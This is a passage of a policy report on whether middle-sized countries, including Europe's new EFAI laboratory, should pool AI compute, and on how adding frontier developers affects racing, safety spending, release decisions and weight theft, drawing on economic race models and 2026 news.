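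Europe could afford a frontier laboratory if it made one a high enough priority. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in late 2026, which is about 0.2% of the EU's annual output. But if the cost of competing quadrupled each year, it would pass 0.7% of output after one year and 3% after two, which is more than most European countries have spent on defence in recent decades. Such growth is unlikely to last, but a government has to decide whether to join before it knows when the growth will stop.

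Abecassis and colleagues suggest competing through new methods and reliability instead of matching American spending. Banks and hospitals may value reliability more than a slightly higher benchmark score. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that spent less and came fairly close to the frontier. This approach is the most promising version of the plan, but it relies on the new laboratory having better ideas than its richer rivals, or at least keeping them secret for longer. Rivals can copy a published idea and apply more compute to it.

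### Access or a laboratory of one's own

Events in 2026 strengthened the political case. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US government later lifted the restriction, but a ministry that had begun to rely on the model would remember losing access.

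A joint laboratory would protect its members against another cut-off of this kind, but not against a cut-off of chips, since most of the hardware would still be American. The blueprint acknowledges this in a note. A country worried about American pressure would therefore still depend on the United States, but for a different part of the supply chain. If new chips were cut off, the laboratory could at least keep using the ones it already had.

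Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy treat building a joint frontier model as one of several strategies. They think the right choice depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, countries can use open models. If it is large and growing, they will badly want frontier access, but catching up will also be hardest. The researchers see control over something the leading developers need, such as chipmaking equipment, as useful in nearly every case.

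*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) also considers both routes, and focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive. The experts behind it, who include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, still want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. At the end of 2025, 15% of the world's AI chips was about 3 million H100e, five times the planned capacity of the gigafactories.

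Access is the better goal for most potential pool members. It costs much less, and a group of large customers could negotiate for it together, as they would for chips. Its main weakness is that a contract with Anthropic did not stop the US government in June. Countries with bargaining power that could lose the most from a cut-off may reasonably want both.

### Europe's joint laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with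 over €1 billion in initial funding.

Private partners have promised €800 million over five years to the laboratory, which will be a non-profit, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). That averages €160 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in two days at its latest rate.

The computing time is worth more. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report, puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips running constantly. EFAI will have under 2% of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025 if the chips are H100s, or about 13% on EuroHPC's scale if they are all Nvidia's newest Vera Rubin accelerators.

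Le Fil IA describes EFAI's subject as new architectures, including models of the physical world, so EFAI does not seem to be competing on size. A small laboratory could make an important discovery in this area, and 100 million GPU-hours allow a great many experiments. But if EFAI finds something that works, it will need a much larger budget to train a frontier model with it, and American companies will be able to try it too, since the laboratory is supposed to be open.

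### One laboratory or ten

Suppose ten countries have a pool of 200,000 H100e. If they give it all to one laboratory, a training run the size of Grok-3's would take about 67 days. If each country takes 20,000 and works alone, the same run would take 22 months, by which time the chips and probably the method would be out of date. But each country could train a model the size of Apertus in three weeks. Splitting the pool could therefore create up to ten developers below the frontier, while a joint laboratory would have some chance of getting close to it.

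Splitting the effort among separate laboratories has advantages. Each country can choose its own languages and priorities, and one bad manager can't ruin the whole effort. If ten laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of finding a much cheaper way to train frontier models, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. A joint laboratory could also try ten approaches, though its leaders would probably favour the ones they already believed in. The blueprint sensibly suggests combining many small exploratory projects with a few large training runs.

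Governments usually find it easier to divide the chips among themselves than to share a laboratory. The country that hosts a joint laboratory gets most of the jobs and the most influence. Members also have to agree on who may use the model, whether to publish it and whether armed forces can have it. Abecassis and colleagues propose having fewer main sites than members, with leaders who can act without asking every government first. They cite as precedents CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Both succeeded, but neither had to replace its main equipment every two years, as a frontier AI laboratory would.

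The EU's tender favours splitting computing power among countries, since most of each state's money stays on its own territory. EuroHPC can counter this by giving free computing time to developers of open frontier models. The EU's half of the public part would be about 102,000 H100e. Giving most of this to one developer would disappoint nearly every other applicant, but it would do more for Europe's chances at the frontier than the rest of the scheme.

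### Counting frontier developers

Whether a pool would add frontier developers depends on how people count them. Laws often use a fixed threshold of training compute. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, while California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from twelve developers: seven American, three Chinese, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Several were far behind the frontier even then. Inflection's listed models, for example, used about 2% of Grok-3's compute.

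No developer based in the EU or in 19 other jurisdictions outside the United States and China had passed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by 30 July 2026, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers judged that the borderline cases, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, both fell short. They relied on outside estimates because developers rarely publish this figure.

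Most forecasts count models instead of developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

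These numbers grow quickly because the thresholds are fixed while chips improve. The number of models close to the largest in training compute is much steadier. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. If each developer released two or three of them, they would come from about five to eight developers. Epoch AI's main forecast was 11 such models in 2030, but its other scenarios ranged from 3, if only one or two developers kept investing, to 56, if investment spread widely.

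A pool could therefore create a frontier developer in law but not in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. EFAI could complete that run within a year's allowance and have 30 million hours left for experiments. California's definition would then cover the model, but it would have been trained with less than a quarter of the compute used for a model from early 2025.

### When a pool adds nobody, or removes someone

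A pool would most likely leave the number of frontier developers unchanged, because its members will mostly use their chips to run existing models. It could even help the current leaders, if hyperscalers rent space in the EU's facilities and use it for their own labs or for OpenAI or Anthropic.

While memory is in short supply, a pool can also take chips from a potential newcomer. The leading developers have large contracts signed well in advance, so the customer who loses out may be a start-up trying to become the sixth or seventh frontier developer. If the pool spread those chips across 40 ministries, there could be one fewer frontier developer than there would otherwise have been, though nobody could prove it because the start-up might have failed anyway.

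Buying power is becoming more concentrated even without a pool. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. Newcomers would then struggle to rent a large block of chips at any price. A pool that reserved capacity for them in advance could still allow them to enter, even without a discount.

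Some proposed joint projects are intended to reduce the number of frontier developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together with private companies. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment gradually and then "fold in remaining projects". Frontier training would take place at a few highly secure facilities, and access to advanced chips would be one of the main reasons to join. If the plan worked, one organisation would replace several. The leading companies have far less reason to join now than in 2024, because they can get the chips themselves.

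Smaller developers would be easier to merge. If Mistral, Cohere and a few national laboratories combined their staff and compute, one developer that might or might not reach the frontier would replace several below it. The merger would reduce the number of frontier developers only if two or more of them would otherwise have reached the frontier separately, and spending figures for 2026 make it doubtful that even one would.

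## How the number of developers affects racing and spending on safety

A pool will most likely not add a frontier developer. If it did, existing frontier developers might respond by moving faster and spending less on safety, which could do more harm than anything the newcomer did.

They would respond this way only if they were in a race, here meaning a competition in which a cautious developer loses its chance of leading. Much competition is not like this. For example, an aircraft maker that skipped its safety tests to launch a year early would lose its customers.

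Several researchers have modelled AI development as a race. In most of their models, adding developers increases the danger, but the effect of each additional developer depends heavily on how many there already are and how close the newcomer gets to the leaders.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

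A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can catch up with the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own. If µ is 5, doing so closes only a fifth of the gap.

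Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by one percentage point then raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ percentage points, however many rivals it has. But the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n with n equal teams. Each team therefore has more reason to cut safety when there are more teams. In equilibrium, safety is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, three teams choose a safety level of 67%, five choose 40% and six choose 33%. If the number of teams doubles and enmity halves, safety stays the same.

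Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Importance of skill | Capabilities each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (µ = 1) | None | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Low (µ = 1) | Its own | 56% | 72% | 76% |
| Low (µ = 1) | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 72% |
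| High (µ = 5) | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High (µ = 5) | Its own | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| High (µ = 5) | Everyone's | 10% | 22% | 25% |

Going from two teams to five is very dangerous when skill matters little, but a sixth team adds only three to seven percentage points of risk because the others have already cut most of their precautions. There is no risk with up to ten teams when skill matters a lot and nobody knows who has it.

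Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then take full precautions and only weak ones skimp on them, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. But each new rival also leads some middling teams to skimp, and the risk rises again slightly with six teams.

If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 40%. A new team that comes third doesn't change the winner's safety. More teams raise the risk in this case only because the top two of six teams are usually closer in capability than the top two of five.

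Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers still keep some models unreleased, but they publish test results and can try each other's products, so the public case now seems to fit best.

### Two uses for the same chips

The model above has no prices, so it cannot show what a discount on chips would do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model that includes them. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer that performs twice as well as its only rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and the disaster harms all of them.

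A more powerful system needs more work to make it equally safe. Jensen and colleagues call this the safety tax and measure it by θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and spending on safety stays the same. They also use α, the percentage gain in safety from 1% more compute spent on safety, and β, the percentage gain in performance from 1% more compute spent on performance. If developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β, and less likely when θ is smaller.

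For example, suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, so α and β are both 0.5 and the threshold for θ is 1. Each developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a fall in prices lets it use four times as much compute for each purpose. Its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 93% if θ is 0.5 and falls to 86% if θ is 1.5. With two such developers, the chance that neither causes a disaster starts at 81% and changes to 86% if θ is 0.5 or 75% if θ is 1.5.

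Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which is mildly reassuring but covers only everyday good behaviour in much weaker systems. Less reassuringly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with AI's help. If safety research is harder to specify than capability research, AI will speed it up less, and performance will improve faster than safety.

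Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically for many combinations of assumptions and kept the patterns that held in all of them, rather than proving their results algebraically. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, so the model shows how a pool might change existing developers' behaviour but not what happens when a pool creates a new developer.

### From two laboratories to five

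In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) varies the number of developers in a model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all of them.

A laboratory will accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough to make up for a later and less likely prize. Each new rival raises this requirement, because there is one more competitor to take the prize from and each laboratory takes account of a smaller share of the danger it creates. In Gan's main example, a month's delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.050 with two laboratories, 0.083 with three and 0.106 with four. A cumulative hazard of 0.1 is roughly a 10% chance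 of catastrophe.

| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three laboratories are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites give far lower median estimates of the danger, 5% to 10%. If the danger is below about 12%, no strength of competition in his model produces a race that fast.

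The differences between the rows are more useful than the levels. In Gan's example, adding a third laboratory greatly increases the harm, a fourth increases it somewhat, and a fifth adds none because the others are already spending everything they can on speed. Five American companies now compete at or near the frontier. If their race resembles Gan's example, most of the harm from competition has already happened, and one more developer would add little to the pace.

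However, this result assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds its own fixed danger, laboratories may slow down somewhat as the field grows beyond three. Gan found that the total risk still rose with each laboratory added, from one up to five.

Gan also assumes that every new laboratory has as much compute as the existing ones. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead assume that firms share a fixed stock of resources. In their model, when more firms share the stock, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The assumption of a fixed stock fits the chip market of 2026 better than Gan's, because while memory is in short supply, most of a pool's chips would otherwise have gone to other customers.

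Competition can also delay AI. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out that a firm may prefer to let rivals deploy a risky system first and learn from what goes wrong. Too few firms then enter. The opposite problem, premature deployment, is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A pool whose members all trained the same kind of model on the same chips would make technologies more alike. A pool that wanted to avoid speeding up the race would therefore do better to back an unusual approach.

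### A discount for everyone

A pool could lower the price for everyone, including OpenAI and Google, if it got new memory factories built.

Even then, the effect on safety would probably be small. In the square-root example, if developers keep their budgets the same in the harmful case where θ is 1.5, a 5% price cut lowers each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 90% to 89.9%, and halving the price lowers it to 88%. Developers might respond to cheaper chips by spending more, which would make the effect larger. But the cost of a given amount of compute has been falling quickly for years without any pool, and a pool's contribution would be hard to notice by comparison.

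Whether cheaper compute helps or harms may also depend on how many firms are racing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner. If there are few firms, it also makes AI safer, because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed. Above a certain number of firms, it makes AI more dangerous. Each firm would then be better off if nobody built AI, but it races because a rival's disaster would harm it whether or not it raced.

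UChicago Harris (2026), the university department where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions. It might, but they would also behave this way if they trusted themselves more than their rivals.

### Chips for developers that are behind

A pool is more likely to serve developers that are far behind the leaders. One could object that such a pool is no cause for worry, because a developer two years behind OpenAI will not make OpenAI rush a launch.

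The models mostly support this objection. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader considers only the second team. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Under one pattern of behaviour in this model, the firm behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader has plenty of time to pause when its rival is far behind, so chips that bring the rival closer shorten the pause.

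An extra laggard can matter more if the leaders agree to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian countries. He had China in mind, but the same limit applies to any developer outside the agreement. Suppose the leaders are eight months ahead of the nearest Chinese laboratory, and a pool helps create a developer four months behind them. The leaders can still slow down by eight months if the new developer joins the agreement, but if it refuses, they can slow down by only four before it overtakes them. A pool could avoid this problem by giving chips only to members that accept any common limit.

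Developers that are behind may also take more risks themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-company race and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends this kind of game to more companies and has language models play it. Under the rules it gives, a safe move costs money and advances a company one step. An unsafe move is free and advances it one and a half steps, but raises the chance of a setback at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins the prize. If the leader always plays safe, a company two steps behind can catch up in four unsafe rounds.

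This is weak evidence about real laboratories. The players were not running real companies, and a setback in the game hit only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI disaster might hit everyone. But the result is plausible, and if it holds for real laboratories, members of a pool that leaves them permanently just behind the leaders may be tempted to cut corners on safety.

Jensen and colleagues compare subsidies for leaders and laggards when one developer is twice as good as the other at turning compute into performance. The subsidised developer pays half price. Some governments offer subsidies close to this size. Shenzhen covers up to 50% of companies' compute costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), and India pays up to 40% for eligible users.

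If the safety tax is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better, because it can then keep up without skimping on safety. If the tax is high, subsidising the weaker one narrows the gap and makes both compete harder, so subsidising the leader is better. At the highest tax levels tested, subsidising neither was best. A pool whose members believe powerful AI is hard to make safe therefore has a reason to keep its chips away from developers in the race and use them to run existing models.

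### Backing one cautious developer

A pool could instead use all its money to support one developer that promised to be careful. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of a disaster arbitrarily small. The developer's rivals become practically unable to compete, so it can stop worrying about speed and use its cheap compute for safety.

A smaller subsidy can lower safety instead. Unless the safety tax is low, the first part of the discount has this effect because it makes the race closer without ending it. Neither the pools now under discussion nor Europe's new joint laboratory, EFAI, could afford a discount beyond that first part.

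The effect of a subsidy also depends on why the developer is cautious. If it thinks safety is difficult while its rival thinks safety is trivial, subsidising the cautious developer is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only a little, this subsidy often backfires. If the developer is cautious because a disaster would hurt it more, subsidising its less careful rival is often safer. The rival has less reason to cut corners once it is ahead, whereas it would cut them to keep up with a subsidised competitor.

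These results apply to developers that want to win and care about safety only because they would lose the prize in a disaster. A public laboratory might care about safety for its own sake. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a laboratory can improve the outcome in some circumstances. UChicago Harris explains that when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

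Gan is less optimistic about competitors' responses. In his model of three racing laboratories, when one almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a rule that bound all three. If one laboratory slows down only slightly, its rivals can speed up, unless the prize for winning is large compared with what each laboratory would be worth anyway. With three laboratories, the prize has to be more than three times that value to prevent this. By Gan's formula, it would have to be more than 15 times that value with five laboratories and more than 24 times with six.

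Those figures are for an existing laboratory that slows down. A pool's cautious laboratory would be an additional one, and the others would still be racing.

Anthropic is the closest thing to a real test. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to be a more safety-conscious developer at the frontier. Amodei argues that such a company can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some argue it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself without human guidance. Anthropic may have both improved its rivals' safety practices and made them hurry. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, so the case can't settle the argument, but it does show that a cautious entrant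 may become one of the fastest developers.

### When second place is worth having

All these models depend on how much better it is to win than to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and customers switch between them, which doesn't fit the usual assumption that the winner of an AI race takes everything.

In Gan's model, if a head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning only half as much as in his main example, three laboratories spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result for two firms. They stop building larger systems sooner if they split the market evenly whatever they do than if the leader gets a bigger share.

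Governments may value winning differently from companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. The researchers assume a safety level of 85% for a country that races. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster worth 0, racing is worth at most 0.85, even to a country that is certain to win. If the winner's advantage is only 0.1, losing safely is worth 0.9. Self-interest alone would then favour a moratorium, as long as the other country also held back.

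Other models of international races are more pessimistic. RAND, the American policy research organisation, modelled countries' choice of whether to accelerate and expects their incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Most of these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, assumes two identical rivals, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be in the race. These models are therefore of little use for predicting what happens when a pool of middle-sized countries joins as a third player.

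The pool could lower the stakes of the race. Countries that worry an American company will control AI and cut them off have a strong reason to want their own developer in front. If the pool guaranteed them access to the winner's models, they would lose much less when another country's developer won. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this would reduce enmity, which makes a race safer in all their scenarios.

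### Safety commitments under pressure

Frontier developers have published rules for when they will hold back a dangerous model. If competition makes developers less careful about safety, these rules should weaken as the gap between rivals narrows.

There is some evidence that a developer's safety precautions can depend on its rivals' conduct. OpenAI's safety policy has a clause that lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky model first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Even so, the clause is the clearest example of competitive pressure in a safety policy, because it makes one company's precautions depend on another's. A careless new frontier developer could trigger it, even with few customers.

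*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. But the company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons at the time, so rivals may not have been the only pressure. In July, an outside review found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols (Iowa Public Radio, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). That fits the theory, though companies also drop rules that turn out to be expensive or useless.

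Developers have also accepted delays while their rivals were close behind. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after cybersecurity researchers rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" under the company's own framework. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

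On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

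The loss is real but modest compared with how fast the company is moving. If Anthropic progresses twice as fast as it did a year ago and loses six weeks, it still does in one year what would have taken about 21 months at the old pace.

The same announcement shows how rivals limit what a company will do alone. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap may partly reflect ordinary caution about an experiment, but it is also what one would expect from a company that fears falling behind. An agreement covering every developer could remove that fear. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the agreement that the White House announced in September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

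### Safety as a selling point

If customers and investors reward caution, a developer loses less by slowing down, and competition might even improve safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News. This is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours had spread that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Either could explain a jump of that size.

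Customers care most about failures that affect them. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data or invent figures, and it can find out fairly soon whether it got one. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a model that helps a stranger build a weapon, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Market pressure therefore probably improves reliability more than it reduces the catastrophic risks in the race models.

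Many companies compete by building products on other developers' models, and they have their own reasons to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that charges such companies for access. The provider and the companies both invest in safety before the companies compete for sales. Each company's later safety costs depend on both investments and on how much it sells. A pool that gave hospitals and small software firms cheap access to existing models would add more companies of this kind but leave the race between frontier developers largely unchanged.

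## Misuse, accidents and concentrated power when more developers hold frontier models

A new developer can do harm even if it doesn't cause rivals to speed up. It might release a model that it wrongly thinks is safe, publish one for anyone to download, or have one stolen. These risks grow with the number of organisations that hold frontier models. But if only a few organisations hold them, those organisations and their governments gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

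### One optimist is enough

Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can act alone, one member's misjudgment is enough to cause a harmful action. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody is biased towards acting. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error, and the group acts too often because its most optimistic member decides.

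Suppose N developers hold a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, the chance is 23% with five holders, 26% with six and 46% with twelve. The sixth holder adds about four percentage points, slightly less than its own 5%, because one of the others might have released the model anyway.

The 5% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. It may be higher for close calls. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement, so each member gets it wrong about 16% of the time and a group of four has an even chance of disaster.

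### When holders think alike

The formula assumes that the holders' mistakes are independent. AI developers use similar methods, read the same papers and often hire the same outside testers, so they probably share some blind spots. Suppose one dangerous model in ten has a flaw that is hard to see, and each holder then has an even chance of missing it, while nobody misses the other nine. Each holder is still wrong 5% of the time on average, but extra holders add much less risk:

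| How the holders decide | Five holders | Twelve holders |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 23% | 46% |
| Each judges alone, but one danger in ten is hard to see | 9.7% | 10% |
| All rely on the same test | 5% | 5% |
| Independent judgements, then a binding majority vote | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

Voting works well only if the judgements are independent. With the hard-to-see flaw, five holders who voted would still be wrong 5% of the time, as often as one holder alone. Sharing test results helps by making each holder less likely to err. If it cut the individual risk from 5% to 1%, twelve independent holders would have an 11% chance of a harmful release, about half the risk with five holders at 5% each.

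Developers also differ in how careful they are. Five developers with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of about 5%. If a pool adds a sixth with a 20% risk, the total rises to about 24%. The pool's members should therefore worry more about which developer they support than about whether there are five or six.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that sensible people would not just follow their own judgement. Each would notice that their choice matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that the others saw a problem. In the essay's example, 15 researchers each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their first impressions, somebody will almost certainly publish it. If they take the others' restraint into account, a researcher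 with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. By the essay's formulas, this lowers the chance that a harmful paper is published to about 43%, while a majority vote would lower it to 2%.

The essay also cites evidence that companies bidding in federal auctions allow for the similar risk of overpaying. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company that overpays at an auction loses its own money. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue while others bear most of the harm, so its errors are unlikely to be as innocent as those in the essay's theoretical model.

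### Votes and vetoes

A law that binds every developer would solve the problem within one country. Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws recreate it between countries, because the government most favourable to an action is the most likely to allow it. A dangerous release would have ten chances to happen with ten national laboratories, each under its own country's rules, but only one with a joint laboratory whose members vote. This is a good argument for a joint laboratory if a pool is going to train frontier models at all.

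However, members should not each get a veto over everything, because the chance that at least one wrongly blocks a useful decision grows with the number of members. If ten governments each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking an urgent security fix, for example, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it.

Restraint has other drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, stresses that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

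Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also warned, in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that better coordination can strengthen groups that already have too much power, such as a criminal cartel. This concern applies to AI. If five companies meet to agree which models are too dangerous to release, they could also declare a newcomer's model too dangerous because it suits them.

### Stolen weights

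A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves of weights. Weights can be stolen even if no developer misjudges whether to release them, so a vote among developers on release would not prevent theft.

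A thief needs only one copy of a frontier model and will probably try the easiest target. A sixth developer with excellent security would therefore add little risk, but one with poor security could make the other five's precautions almost useless. The poorly secured developer adds this risk only if its model is worth stealing, since few thieves would bother with a model weaker than one they can download legally.

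Joint training can also create more targets for theft. The plan for middle-sized countries to share the cost of training but run the model separately would put a copy of the weights in every member country. If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is almost 10%. Running the model at a single well-guarded site would reduce this to about 1%, but the host could then cut off the other members, leaving them with much the same dependence that made them want their own model.

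### Open release

Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it, and nobody can withdraw it from them. Researchers can also study it in ways a closed model does not allow.

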